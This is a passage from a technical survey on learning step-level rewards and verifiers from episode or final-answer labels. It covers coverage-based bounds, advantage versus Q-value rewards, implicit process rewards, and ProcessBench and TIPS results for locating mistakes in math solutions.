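| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
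| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Circling near a boundary | 83.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Moving to goals | 10.3 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| Pressing buttons | −10.7 | −15.1 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL was much safer in the three tasks with a speed limit, with little or no loss of return. Its results were mixed in the navigation tasks, where the danger comes from touching obstacles or crossing boundaries. This is probably because a speeding robot speeds for much of an episode, so most excerpts show it, while a collision may last only a few steps.

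The original dataset records the true cost of every step. Burnwal and colleagues removed these costs before training, as the problem required. They evaluated only the policies and did not use the recorded costs to test whether the network had identified the dangerous steps.

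## What is guaranteed when a policy is trained on learned step rewards

Experiments on simulated robots show that policies trained on learned step rewards can work, but the experiments don't show how far such a policy may fall short of the best one. Several theorems published since 2025 address this question.

A learner fits step rewards to the returns of old episodes and then uses them to choose a new policy. That policy produces different episodes, for which the learned rewards may predict returns less accurately. For example, suppose an agent moves left or right at each step of a 100-step game, and the old episodes come from an agent that moved at random. Suppose also that the learned reward is 0.01 too high for every left move and 0.01 too low for every right move. These errors nearly cancel in a random episode, so the predicted return is typically off by only 0.1. But for a policy that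 always moves left, the predicted return is too high by 1.

### Coverage of steps and of whole episodes

How much an error can grow depends on how well the old episodes cover what the new policy will do. The *coverage coefficient*, C, is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new policy reaches a state and takes an action there to how often the data-collecting policy does. Another version compares the probabilities of whole episodes under the two policies.

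In the left-right game, suppose the state is only the step number. At each step, a policy that always moves left does so with probability 1 and the random agent with probability 1/2, so C is 2. The episode "left at every step" has probability 1 under the new policy and 1/2^H under the random one, so the coefficient for whole episodes is 2^H, or about 10³⁰ for 100 steps.

The gap is this large because many different episodes pass through the same states. If the state recorded every earlier move, as it does for a language model, C would also be 2^H. Both coefficients are small when the new policy resembles the old one. If the old agent already moved left 99% of the time, the coefficient for whole episodes of 100 steps would be 2.7.

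### Why covering the steps is enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie analysed the basic method, which fits step rewards with the bag-level loss. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and assume that the learner searches N reward functions that include the true one. With m episodes, the error in the predicted average return of any policy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

√(H³ · C · ln(N/δ) / m).

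C is the coefficient for steps, so the number of episodes needed grows with H³ and not with 2^H.

The proof uses the fact that the same continuations are possible from a state, whichever route led to it. If the learned rewards fit the old returns well, the error accumulated on reaching a state must therefore be nearly the same on every route. States where this fails must be rare in the old episodes, and the new policy can visit them at most C times as often. So most of the new policy's episodes stay entirely in states where the accumulated error barely varies between routes, which prevents a large error from building up. The argument uses C once for each state, whereas comparing whole episodes would multiply the ratios for all H steps.

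Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, simplified the proof and improved the dependence on H. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, use the improved result in this form:

(error in the new policy's average return)² ≤ H · C · (mean squared error on old returns).

In the left-right game, the mean squared error on old returns is 0.01, so the bound is 100 × 2 × 0.01 = 2. The actual squared error for the policy that always moves left is 1, so the bound cannot be tightened by more than a factor of two in general.

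A learner that picks the policy with the highest predicted return needs data with good coverage of every policy it might pick. Otherwise it may pick a policy that often takes actions that are rare in the data and whose learned rewards are too high. The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which evaluates each policy using unfavourable rewards that still fit the data. The guarantee then requires good coverage of only the best policy.

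### Advantages and Q-values as step rewards

Some methods run extra episodes from intermediate states to measure how promising each action is. For a fixed policy μ, the *Q-value* of an action in a given state is the average remaining return if the agent takes that action and then follows μ. The action's *advantage* is its Q-value minus the average remaining return if the agent simply follows μ from that state.

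Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved that the advantages of any policy μ can serve as step rewards. By a standard identity, the advantages of μ along another policy's episodes add up, on average, to that policy's return minus the return of μ. Since the return of μ is fixed, the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest return. This holds even if μ is a bad policy, but the learner has to estimate the advantages accurately in every state a new policy might reach.

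Q-values do not have this property. Suppose an agent's only choice is whether to move left and earn 1 point immediately or move right and earn half a point two steps later. The policy μ moves left.

| First move | True rewards | Q-values | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 0, 0 (total 1) | 1, 0, 0 (total 1) | 0, 0, 0 (total 0) |
| Right | 0, 0, 0.5 (total 0.5) | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (total 1.5) | −0.5, 0, 0 (total −0.5) |

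A policy trained on Q-values moves right, because the Q-values count the delayed half-point three times. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie constructed a problem where training on Q-values loses at least a third of the maximum return. Scoring a partial solution by how often a model can finish it correctly produces such Q-values. RUDDER's credits are closer to advantages, and IRCR's rewards are closer to Q-values.

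### A sharper bound for sums

Ren and Xie assume that each step's reward is between 0 and 1, so returns lie between 0 and H. Their algorithm, OPAC, is pessimistic. In each round, it searches for step rewards and long-term values that fit the data but make the current policy look poor compared with the policy that collected the data. It then shifts the current policy towards actions with high estimated values. When C is constant, about H⁴/ε² episodes are enough to get within ε of the best return. Ren and Xie also proved that some problems require that many episodes with any method, so the upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors.

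Comparing this with the earlier theorem requires putting both on the same scale. An error of ε in returns between 0 and H is an error of ε/H in returns between 0 and 1, so rescaling changes the number of episodes by a factor of H². The table leaves out C, constants and logarithms.

| Result | Returns from 0 to 1 | Returns from 0 to H |
|---|---|---|
| Step rewards, necessary | H/ε² | H³/ε² |
| Returns only, necessary and sufficient (Ren and Xie) | H²/ε² | H⁴/ε² |
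| Returns only, sufficient (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie) | H³/ε² | H⁵/ε² |

The first row is a bound from 2021 that Ren and Xie cite. By this comparison, the bound is larger by a factor of H when only returns are seen. The conversion is slightly unfair to Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's result, because they allow a single step to earn the whole return, while Ren and Xie limit each step to 1/H of the maximum. The omitted logarithms can also matter. One is the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions, which is about 0.7H when there are 2^H candidates.

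Ren and Xie prove a similar guarantee for data that show only which of two episodes someone preferred. Its constant can be very large, because when one episode is much better than another, the preference is almost certain and gives little information about the size of the difference. If each extra point of return multiplies the odds of preferring an episode by e, the constant makes the bound on the number of episodes about 44,000 times larger for H = 10.

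### How much of the cost is noise

Busa-Fekete and colleagues proved that the number of bags needed in LLP barely depends on the bag size, so a factor of H⁴ for episodes may seem surprising. Neither paper compares the two results, but the problem Ren and Xie use to prove their lower bound is simple enough to allow a comparison.

It is a version of the left-right game. At each step, the better action earns (1 + Δ)/2 on average and the worse one earns (1 − Δ)/2. The learner has random episodes, each labeled either 0 or H. The label is H with probability equal to the true return divided by H, so it equals the true return on average but is very noisy.

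The learner can find the better action at one step by comparing the average label of episodes with a left move there to the average of those with a right move. The two averages should differ by Δ, but with m episodes, chance typically shifts the difference by 2s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of a label. The learner therefore needs about s²/Δ² episodes. Choosing wrongly at half the steps loses HΔ/2 points, so a target loss of ε corresponds to a Δ of about ε/H. The table gives the resulting episode counts for four kinds of label, omitting constant factors.

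| What the learner sees | Episodes needed | H = 100, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A label of 0 or 1 for every step | H²/ε² | 10,000 |
| The sum of those labels | H³/ε² | 1,000,000 |
| One label, either 0 or H | H⁴/ε² | 100,000,000 |
| The exact return | H | 100 |

The sum in the second row has the same kind of noise as a count of positives in LLP, where each instance's label varies independently. The first row uses a million step labels (10,000 episodes with 100 labels each) and the second row needs a million sums, so one label on an episode is worth about as much as one label on a step, which agrees with LLP. Longer episodes still need more labels because each extra step adds a choice to learn and because losses at single steps add up in the return. LLP guarantees are for the average error per instance with a fixed class of predictors, so they include neither effect.

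The increase from H³ to H⁴ comes entirely from the noise in a label of 0 or H. This kind of noise can occur in a game that ends in a win or a loss, but not in a points total recorded without error. With exact returns, each episode gives one equation for the unknown step rewards, and slightly more than H random episodes are usually enough to find every better action. Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor of H in their comparison to compressing H rewards into one label. In this game, summing the step labels adds one factor of H and the all-or-nothing noise adds another.

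### When every step has to be right

Ren and Xie also studied labels that are not sums. In their *all-success* problem, one of the two actions is right at each step, and the label is 1 only if the agent takes the right action at all H steps. The data again come from random choices, so C is still 2, but Ren and Xie proved that any learner may need on the order of 2^H episodes.

With 20 steps, only one sequence of moves in about a million succeeds. Ten thousand random episodes have about a 1% chance of including it, and if they don't, they rule out at most 10,000 of the million sequences. By Ren and Xie's formula, the learner needs more than 262,000 episodes to guarantee an average success rate within 1/8 of the best policy's. The theorem for sums does not apply because the verdict is not a sum of rewards that depend only on the step number and the action. If the state recorded all earlier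 moves, the last step's reward could equal the verdict, but C would then be 2^H.

This is consistent with Sabato and Tishby's proof that the number of bags needed to label new bags grows only with the logarithm of the bag size. A learner can predict verdicts almost perfectly without knowing the right action at any step. With 20 random steps, for example, the rule "every episode fails" is right more than 99.9999% of the time. Excluding that rule would require a permitted error below 1/2^H. The number of bags in such guarantees also grows with the inverse of the permitted error, so it would again be at least of the order of 2^H.

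The exponential bound depends on success being rare in the data. If the old policy already gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time, 37% of its episodes succeed, and a single success shows the right action at every step.

Ren and Xie measure how much information a combination rule destroys with a coefficient κ. For two candidate reward functions, it divides

(sum over steps of the mean squared difference in step reward) / (mean squared difference in predicted label),

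and κ is the largest value of this ratio for any pair of candidates. Take two candidates in the all-success problem that disagree about the right action at every step. Their step rewards always differ by 1, so the numerator is H. Their predicted labels differ on only two sequences out of 2^H, so the denominator is 2/2^H. For 20 steps, κ is therefore at least 10 million.

Another coefficient, χ, measures how much the estimates of long-term value hide differences between step rewards. In the all-success problem, a right step and a wrong one have almost the same value if the agent will probably fail later anyway. When κ and χ are both moderate, a version of OPAC needs a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with H. This version has to know the combination rule, and the rule must allow it to compute values backwards from the last step.

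The learner can find a good policy even when κ is large. When the episode score is a sum of step rewards, κ is infinite if two candidate reward functions differ by a potential function, because they predict the same return for every episode. Ren and Xie's guarantee for sums still applies, because it concerns the policy and does not require the learner to recover the true step rewards.

### Agents that collect their own data

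All these results assume a fixed set of old episodes. Chen and colleagues proved that an agent can also learn from returns while exploring. If returns lie between 0 and 1, it needs about H³/ε² episodes, multiplied by the best coverage coefficient that any data could provide for all the policies it considers. Their method chooses reward and value estimates together. An agent that first fits a reward model and then explores according to it can get stuck, because if the model is wrong, the agent may avoid the episodes that would correct it. Their two-step problem, in which learning from returns takes exponentially more episodes than learning from step rewards, shows that a simple reward function is not enough to make exploration efficient when the agent sees only returns.

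### When later steps erase the evidence

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, proves an exponential limit of a different kind, in which evidence about an early step fades as later steps follow. The model describes a process with a pass-or-fail result that depends only on its final state. Each stage multiplies the statistical difference between a good and a bad earlier state by at most η, a number below 1. Starting from a signal of strength S, m results can therefore reveal the quality of a step only if it lies within about

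ln(mS)/ln(1/η)

stages of the end. In Emadi's example of a 50-stage semiconductor process, S is 0.2 and a factory tests 10,000 finished wafers. If η is 0.85, the limit is 47 stages, so the final test cannot assess the earliest ones. If η is 0.90, the limit is 72 and the final test is enough.

This bound does not apply to every episode score. In the left-right game, later steps do not erase the points from the first step, which still count in the final return. The bound also assumes that the learner evaluates a step only by its effect on the distribution of results. If the same rule governs early and late steps, a learner that uses this fact could learn the rule from the late steps and apply it to the early ones.

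Emadi's model also assumes a fixed behaviour policy. In the chest game, finding the key doesn't affect the result if the agent always takes the wrong corridor afterwards, but it does once the agent learns to take the right one, so η can change as the policy improves. Emadi notes that the coverage coefficient in this model grows exponentially with the number of steps, so Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's theorem gives no useful guarantee here. Each intermediate check restarts the fading, and if η is the same at every stage, evenly spaced checks minimise the number of samples needed for the hardest step.

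## Verifiers trained on final answers as judges of reasoning steps

A policy can be good even if the step rewards it trained on are wrong about individual steps, but a verifier used to find the mistake in a written solution has to judge individual steps correctly. Since 2021, researchers have trained verifiers on final answers alone, first to choose between solutions and later to find the step that went wrong.

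### Choosing between solutions

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They had a language model, the generator, write 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right. A second model, the verifier, learned to predict that label. On a new problem, the generator writes 100 solutions and the verifier picks the one it rates highest. Using the verifier helped about as much as making the generator 30 times larger.

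The verifier trains with the instance-level loss, predicting after every token whether the whole solution will be judged correct. With unlimited data, the best prediction for a partial solution is the probability that the generator will reach the right answer from there. A verifier trained this way learned more slowly than one that made a single prediction at the end, but eventually overtook it. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that predicting after every token encourages a verifier to judge the reasoning instead of memorising the right answers.

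Two of their other results suggest that the verifiers judged solutions superficially. A small verifier still helped a much larger generator, which they take as a sign that the verifier often relied on coarse heuristics. Choosing from more than 400 solutions made the results worse, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

### Agreement with step labels

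Uesato et al. (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared an outcome-trained verifier's predictions with human labels on the steps of GSM8K solutions. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution. Steps before it counted as correct, and steps from the mistake onwards as incorrect. The verifier's predictions agreed more closely with these step labels than with the final-answer labels it had trained on. The researchers found this somewhat surprising and warned that it might be specific to the dataset.

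An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose solutions have four steps, each step has a 10% chance of introducing a mistake, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. After any sound start, the final answer has at least a 73% chance (0.9³) of being right. A perfect outcome predictor that rounds to yes or no therefore predicts "correct" after every sound start and "incorrect" after every mistake. Its predictions match all the step labels but match the final verdict only 88% of the time, because some solutions go wrong after a sound start.

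If the chance of a mistake is 30% per step, a sound first step leads to a right answer only 34% of the time. The same predictor therefore predicts "incorrect" after one or two sound steps. It now agrees with more of the final verdicts (85%) than the step labels (70%), which reverses the pattern. An outcome-trained verifier can therefore seem to judge steps when the generator is usually right, but no longer seem to do so on harder problems.

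Uesato and colleagues also measured how often a solution with the right answer contained a faulty step. The table shows three ways of choosing from 96 solutions by the same generator, trained on human-written solutions.

| Method of choosing | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome-trained verifier | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Step-trained verifier | 14.1% | 3.5% |

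The difference between the two verifiers is too small to interpret. The 4.4% would be 0.6% if a solution counted as faulty only when both annotators found a fault, and 8.3% if one annotator was enough. The step-trained verifier also started from the outcome-trained one and learned from only 1,560 labelled solutions.

Their reinforcement learning results are better evidence that the outcome-trained verifier had learned something about steps. When the generator trained on its own solutions with right answers, 12.4% of the right-answer solutions the verifier picked contained faulty steps. When it trained instead on the solutions the verifier rated highest, the figure fell to 5.5%.

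Lightman and colleagues found a larger gap between outcome and step labels on harder problems. Their outcome-trained verifier had about ten times as many training solutions as their step-trained one, but did only slightly better than majority voting on competition mathematics. They also had each verifier choose from 100 solutions to each of 234 questions from recent exams. The step-trained verifier got 72.9% right, the outcome-trained one 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The outcome-trained verifier's overall lead over voting came from the two mathematics competitions, and it did worse than voting on the calculus, chemistry and physics exams.

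### Step scores from a ratio of probabilities

In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) found a way to get step scores from an outcome-trained model without any further training. They compare two language models, a reference model that stays fixed and a copy of it that they train. The score of a whole solution y is

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained and reference models give to the text of the solution, and β is a constant. Training raises this score for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the others.

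A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the tokens before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

r(y) = Σᵢ β log(π(yᵢ | earlier tokens)/π_ref(yᵢ | earlier tokens)).

A step's score is the sum of the terms for its tokens. The table shows an invented three-step solution with β = 1 and two trained models, X and Y.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole solution |
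|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model's probability | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Model X's probability | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Score from model X | 0.18 | −1.39 | 0 | −1.20 |
| Model Y's probability | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Score from model Y | 0 | 0 | −1.20 | −1.20 |

In both cases, the step scores add up to the solution's score, apart from rounding. Model X attributes the error to the second step and model Y to the third, and we can't tell which is right from the verdict on this solution.

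The step scores do have a definite meaning. Let q_t be the total score of the first t steps. Yuan and colleagues prove that

q_t = β log E[exp(r(y)/β)],

where E averages over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the solution. The quantity exp(r(y)/β) is the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). Averaging it over the reference model's endings cancels π_ref for the remaining tokens. The trained model's probabilities for all possible endings add up to 1, so only the ratio for the first t steps is left.

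This average lies between the ordinary average and the maximum. If two endings are equally likely and have scores of 0 and 1, q_t is 0.62 for β = 1 and 0.97 for β = 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used. A step's score is the change in q_t, so it is similar to a RUDDER credit.

If the score of every possible solution is known, the formula determines every step score, so no potential function can be added. Models X and Y must therefore differ on some other solutions to the problem. In practice, training covers only a few of the possible solutions.

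The split into steps is exact for any two language models, even if the trained one has learned nothing about mathematics, so its exactness is no evidence that low-scoring steps are wrong. Even a model that scored whole solutions perfectly would give a low score to a sound step that leads into a difficult calculation, and a score near zero to a mistake that does not affect the answer. Measuring how often mistakes can be identified from the scores requires comparing the scores with labelled steps.

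The original experiments did not make that comparison. Yuan and colleagues trained on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems and tested how well the model chose among solutions from three generators. The best version averaged 50.4% correct. A verifier trained on step labels estimated from *rollouts*, or repeated attempts to finish a partial solution, averaged 47.8%. Another version of the implicit method scored 48.4% with about 1/39 as much computation. The reference model scored 45.8% without any of this training, so much of the ability to choose was already present before it.

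Adding step labels during training did not improve the implicit model. Yuan and colleagues warn that this does not show step labels are useless, because their labels came from rollouts and contained errors, and a different training method might have used them better.

### Sensitivity to wording

Scores based on the probability of a text can depend too much on its wording. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit reward models, which score a text this way, with explicit ones, which calculate a score from the network's internal representation of the text. The researchers trained both kinds on the same data, starting from the same language models.

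In one experiment, explicit and implicit models learned to prefer answers that agree with a statement over answers that disagree. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. When the researchers rephrased the answers, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. The researchers attribute these errors to competition between tokens, in which raising the probability of one word during training can lower the probability of other words that would fit in the same place, including synonyms.

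Another experiment tested whether implicit models do badly because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The models had to recognise a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. They ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly but could not produce any correct routes.

Implicit models generalised as well as explicit models, or better, when the subject changed, for example from general conversation to mathematics or code. Razin and colleagues studied whole answers, so the effect on single steps is an inference. But people can word the same algebraic step in many ways, and a score that depends on the wording could mark a sound step as a mistake.

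### Partial solutions as instances

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia and colleagues, June 2026) applied the any-positive rule to partial solutions, with "wrong" as the positive label. Its strict-maximum model became an outcome model because the last partial solution alone determines the verdict. On 1,024 wrong solutions, the model's predicted probability of a mistake stayed near zero until the last step and then rose sharply. Its ability to locate mistakes improved early in training and then collapsed.

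They replaced the maximum with a weighted average. If p_t is the predicted probability that the first t steps contain a mistake, the prediction for the whole solution is

w₁p₁ + … + w_Tp_T, where w_t = exp(p_t/α) / (exp(p₁/α) + … + exp(p_T/α)).

The weights depend on the predictions, so partial solutions that look faulty count for more. A very small temperature α gives the maximum, and a very large one gives the unweighted average.

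Suppose a wrong solution has four steps and the mistake is in the third. The table shows the prediction for the whole solution, which should be 1, under three sets of step predictions.

| Step predictions | Maximum | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 (correct) | 1 | 0.993 | 0.731 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 (last step only) | 1 | 0.980 | 0.475 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (every step) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the maximum, the loss is no lower for the correct predictions than for ones that flag only the last step. With the weighted average it is lower, especially when α = 1, but flagging the two sound steps as well lowers it further. Only solutions with right answers counteract this, because flagging their steps raises the loss.

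Jia and colleagues prove that the right solutions can be enough to identify the correct labels. They assume that, for some number M, sound partial solutions are at most M times as likely to occur in wrong solutions as in right ones. Under this assumption, if α is small enough and we ignore partial solutions that never occur, the expected loss has a single minimum, at the correct labels. Any sequence of classifiers whose expected loss approaches this minimum also approaches the correct labels.

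They call the assumption mild, but like Doran and Ray's, it fails for problems that the generator never solves. The theorem also concerns the minimum of the loss with unlimited data, and does not guarantee that training will reach it. The program treats the weights as constants in each update because otherwise an early wrong guess about the faulty step can reinforce itself.

### Results on ProcessBench

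*ProcessBench* directly tests the ability to find mistakes. It contains about 3,400 solutions to problems from four sources, ranging from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad mathematics (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH), and annotators marked the first mistake, if any, in each. A verifier must identify that step or report that there is no mistake. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with mistakes and its accuracy on those without, so a verifier that accepts every solution scores zero.

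Jia and colleagues trained several methods on the same 7-billion-parameter model. PQM, the closest competing method, learns to rank the steps and needs an estimate of where the first mistake is.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from rollouts | 59.2 | 31.1 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 27.8 |
| Implicit model | 45.2 | 36.3 | 23.5 | 25.1 | 32.5 |
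| PQM | 55.7 | 43.9 | 28.5 | 24.5 | 38.1 |
| Softmax-weighted average | 65.7 | 48.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 40.2 |

The softmax-weighted method has the best average but ranks third on Omni-MATH, where it correctly located only 11% of the mistakes. It accepted 85% of the sound solutions there, so its main weakness is missing mistakes.

Jia and colleagues tried 20 temperatures and kept the one with the highest F1 on the MATH problems in ProcessBench. The model was trained only on final answers, but choosing its temperature this way required human step labels. They chose cut-offs for PQM and the implicit model on the same problems, so those methods got a similar benefit from the labels. Without the MATH results, the lead over PQM shrinks from about two points to one.

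The best temperature also varied. It was 1.0 in the main experiment, 0.2 with a different model and training set, and 0.03 on questions from 14 subjects, including law and physics. The theorem guarantees only that a small enough value exists, and someone with only final answers would not know which value to use.

### Right answers reached by wrong steps

Jia and colleagues also measured how much it hurts their method to label faulty solutions "correct" when they reach the right answer. They started from about 30,000 solutions whose steps people had labelled, marked each solution as wrong if it contained any mistake, and discarded the step labels. With these clean labels and a newer 4-billion-parameter model, their method scored 64.3 on ProcessBench, close to the score of a model trained on the step labels.

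They then replaced some of the sound solutions with faulty ones still labelled "correct". Replacing 5% lowered the score to 62.4, and replacing 20% lowered it to 62.0. This suggests that mislabelled solutions explain little of the difference between 64.3 and the 40.2 in the main experiment, which also used a different model and different solutions.

Real mistakes of this kind may do more harm than the planted ones. In the experiment, a sample of faulty solutions was labelled "correct", so similar mistakes still appeared in many solutions labelled "wrong". In real data, the mistakes in solutions labelled "correct" are the ones that tend not to change the answer. If rounding too early still gives the right answer 80% of the time, a verifier will learn that it is usually acceptable, and more data will only make it more confident. Blum and Kalai's reduction has the same problem when wrong labels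 fall mostly on particular instances.

Solutions in which the writer notices and corrects a mistake also break the rule, because they contain a faulty step but still reach the right answer by valid reasoning. Jia and colleagues suggest removing the retracted parts before scoring the rest, but only as a possible extension.

### Rewarding only the final verdict

All these verifiers output numbers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, by Fan, Cong and colleagues (September 2026), introduced TIPS, which trains a language model to check solutions in writing. The model reasons at length about a solution, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then predicts whether the answer is right. The reward is 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels.

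Training uses a form of GRPO. The model writes several responses to the same solution, and each response's credit is its reward minus the group's average. If six of eight responses give the right verdict, those six each get a credit of 0.25 and the other two each get −0.75. Every token in a response gets that response's credit, including the step labels.

This scheme can reward careful checking even though nobody grades the checking itself. Suppose a solution contains a mistake that half of the responses find. Those that find it give the right verdict 95% of the time, and those that miss it 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.625, so responses that find the mistake get an average credit of 0.325 and those that miss it get −0.325. However, a response that identifies a sound step as the mistake and concludes "wrong" gets as much credit as one that identifies the faulty step.

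Fan and colleagues support their method with a bound from information theory. Let Z be the model's written reasoning, Y the true step labels, D the true verdict, and R the model's internal representation of the solution before it starts to reason. They prove that

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is the information about the step labels that the reasoning adds to R. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the verdict before reasoning. The second is the uncertainty that corresponds to the model's error rate P_e, and the third is the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain if we knew all the step labels.

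For example, suppose half of the solutions are right and the model cannot tell which at first glance, so H(D | R) is 1 bit. An error rate of 10% gives a second term of 0.47 bits. If the step labels would predict the verdict with 95% accuracy, the third term is about 0.29 bits. The reasoning must then contain at least 0.24 bits of information about the steps.

The bound is at most 1 bit because the verdict is either yes or no. Locating a mistake takes more information. If half of all ten-step solutions contain a mistake, and the first mistake is equally likely to be at any step, identifying the first mistake, or that there is none, takes 2.7 bits. Reasoning that consisted only of "this is wrong" or "this is right" would also satisfy the bound. The theorem therefore shows that the reasoning must contain some information about whether there is a mistake, but not that it identifies where the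 mistake is.

Fan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on 3,200 solutions labelled only by their final answers.

| F1 on ProcessBench | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.1 | 70.1 | 59.5 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| After training | 89.5 | 87.7 | 83.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |

The trained model scored higher than a 72-billion-parameter verifier trained on step labels from rollouts and a stronger model (78.3). It also beat GPT-5.4 (79.4) and Claude 4.7 Opus (79.3), which received only instructions, but scored below o1-mini (87.9). Its score for choosing the best of eight solutions rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%, so testing that alone would have missed most of the improvement.

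A second TIPS model averaged 77.7. Two annotators also examined its feedback on 60 solutions. The model found the first mistake, or correctly found none, in 47 of them, and its explanation was also accurate in 38 of those 47.

The improvements were smaller and less even for agents that search the web or use software tools. On AgentProcessBench, a similar test for such agents, three models' average accuracy in finding the first error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. On individual task sets, the change ranged from a fall of 3.2 points to a rise of 17.2. Fan and colleagues attribute this to a looser connection between steps and outcomes. An agent can fail because it never looked something up, even if no step it took was wrong.

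### Whether outcome labels taught the skill or drew it out

The model may already have been able to judge steps, and the 25-point rise may have come from learning to do so more consistently from the 3,200 yes-or-no labels. Several results favour this explanation over the alternative, that the labels taught the model to judge steps in the first place.

The largest gain was on the easiest problems. Before training, the model was worse at locating mistakes in grade-school arithmetic than in competition mathematics, although it could solve 80% of the problems in AIME 2026, a hard competition. It could therefore probably check simple sums, but did not check them reliably or report the results properly.

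Written reasoning was also essential. Fan and colleagues trained a related model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in two ways with the same outcome labels. Its F1 rose by 13.9 points when it could reason before answering, but by only 0.7 points when it had to give its labels immediately. In the second case, its verdicts on final answers got worse. The outcome labels were therefore useful only when the model could write out a check that training could reinforce.

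Fan and colleagues used the implicit method to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 197,000 labelled solutions, sixty times as many labels as TIPS used, and got an F1 of 41.5. The untrained model scored 63.8 when they simply asked it to check the steps. The additional labels did not make up for discarding the model's existing ability to check steps in writing.

Fan and colleagues argue that TIPS does more than improve general mathematical ability. They trained the same model to solve problems, again rewarding right answers. It improved on AIME problems, but its F1 on ProcessBench fell from 63.8 to 62.8. This rules out better problem-solving as the explanation, but does not show whether TIPS taught the model to check or made it check more reliably. A stronger test would train the model on shuffled verdicts. If its F1 rose almost as much as with the real ones, the gain would come from practice at writing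 checks rather than from the content of the labels.

The evidence so far suggests that the labels mostly strengthened a skill the model already had. The theory of learning from bags does not predict that 3,200 verdicts could teach a learner with no prior knowledge to tell which steps are sound. A pretrained model has already learned a lot about what sound steps look like, so training on the verdicts only has to favour the responses that use this knowledge.

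The method also depends on the model it starts from. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model, quickly became better at predicting final verdicts under TIPS, but its step judgements improved only briefly and then got worse. Fan and colleagues think it learned a shortcut for recognising wrong solutions. A version first trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, improved on both measures and kept its gains. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and responses start to get shorter, both of which can be seen without step labels. Verdict accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem, because it improved in both models.
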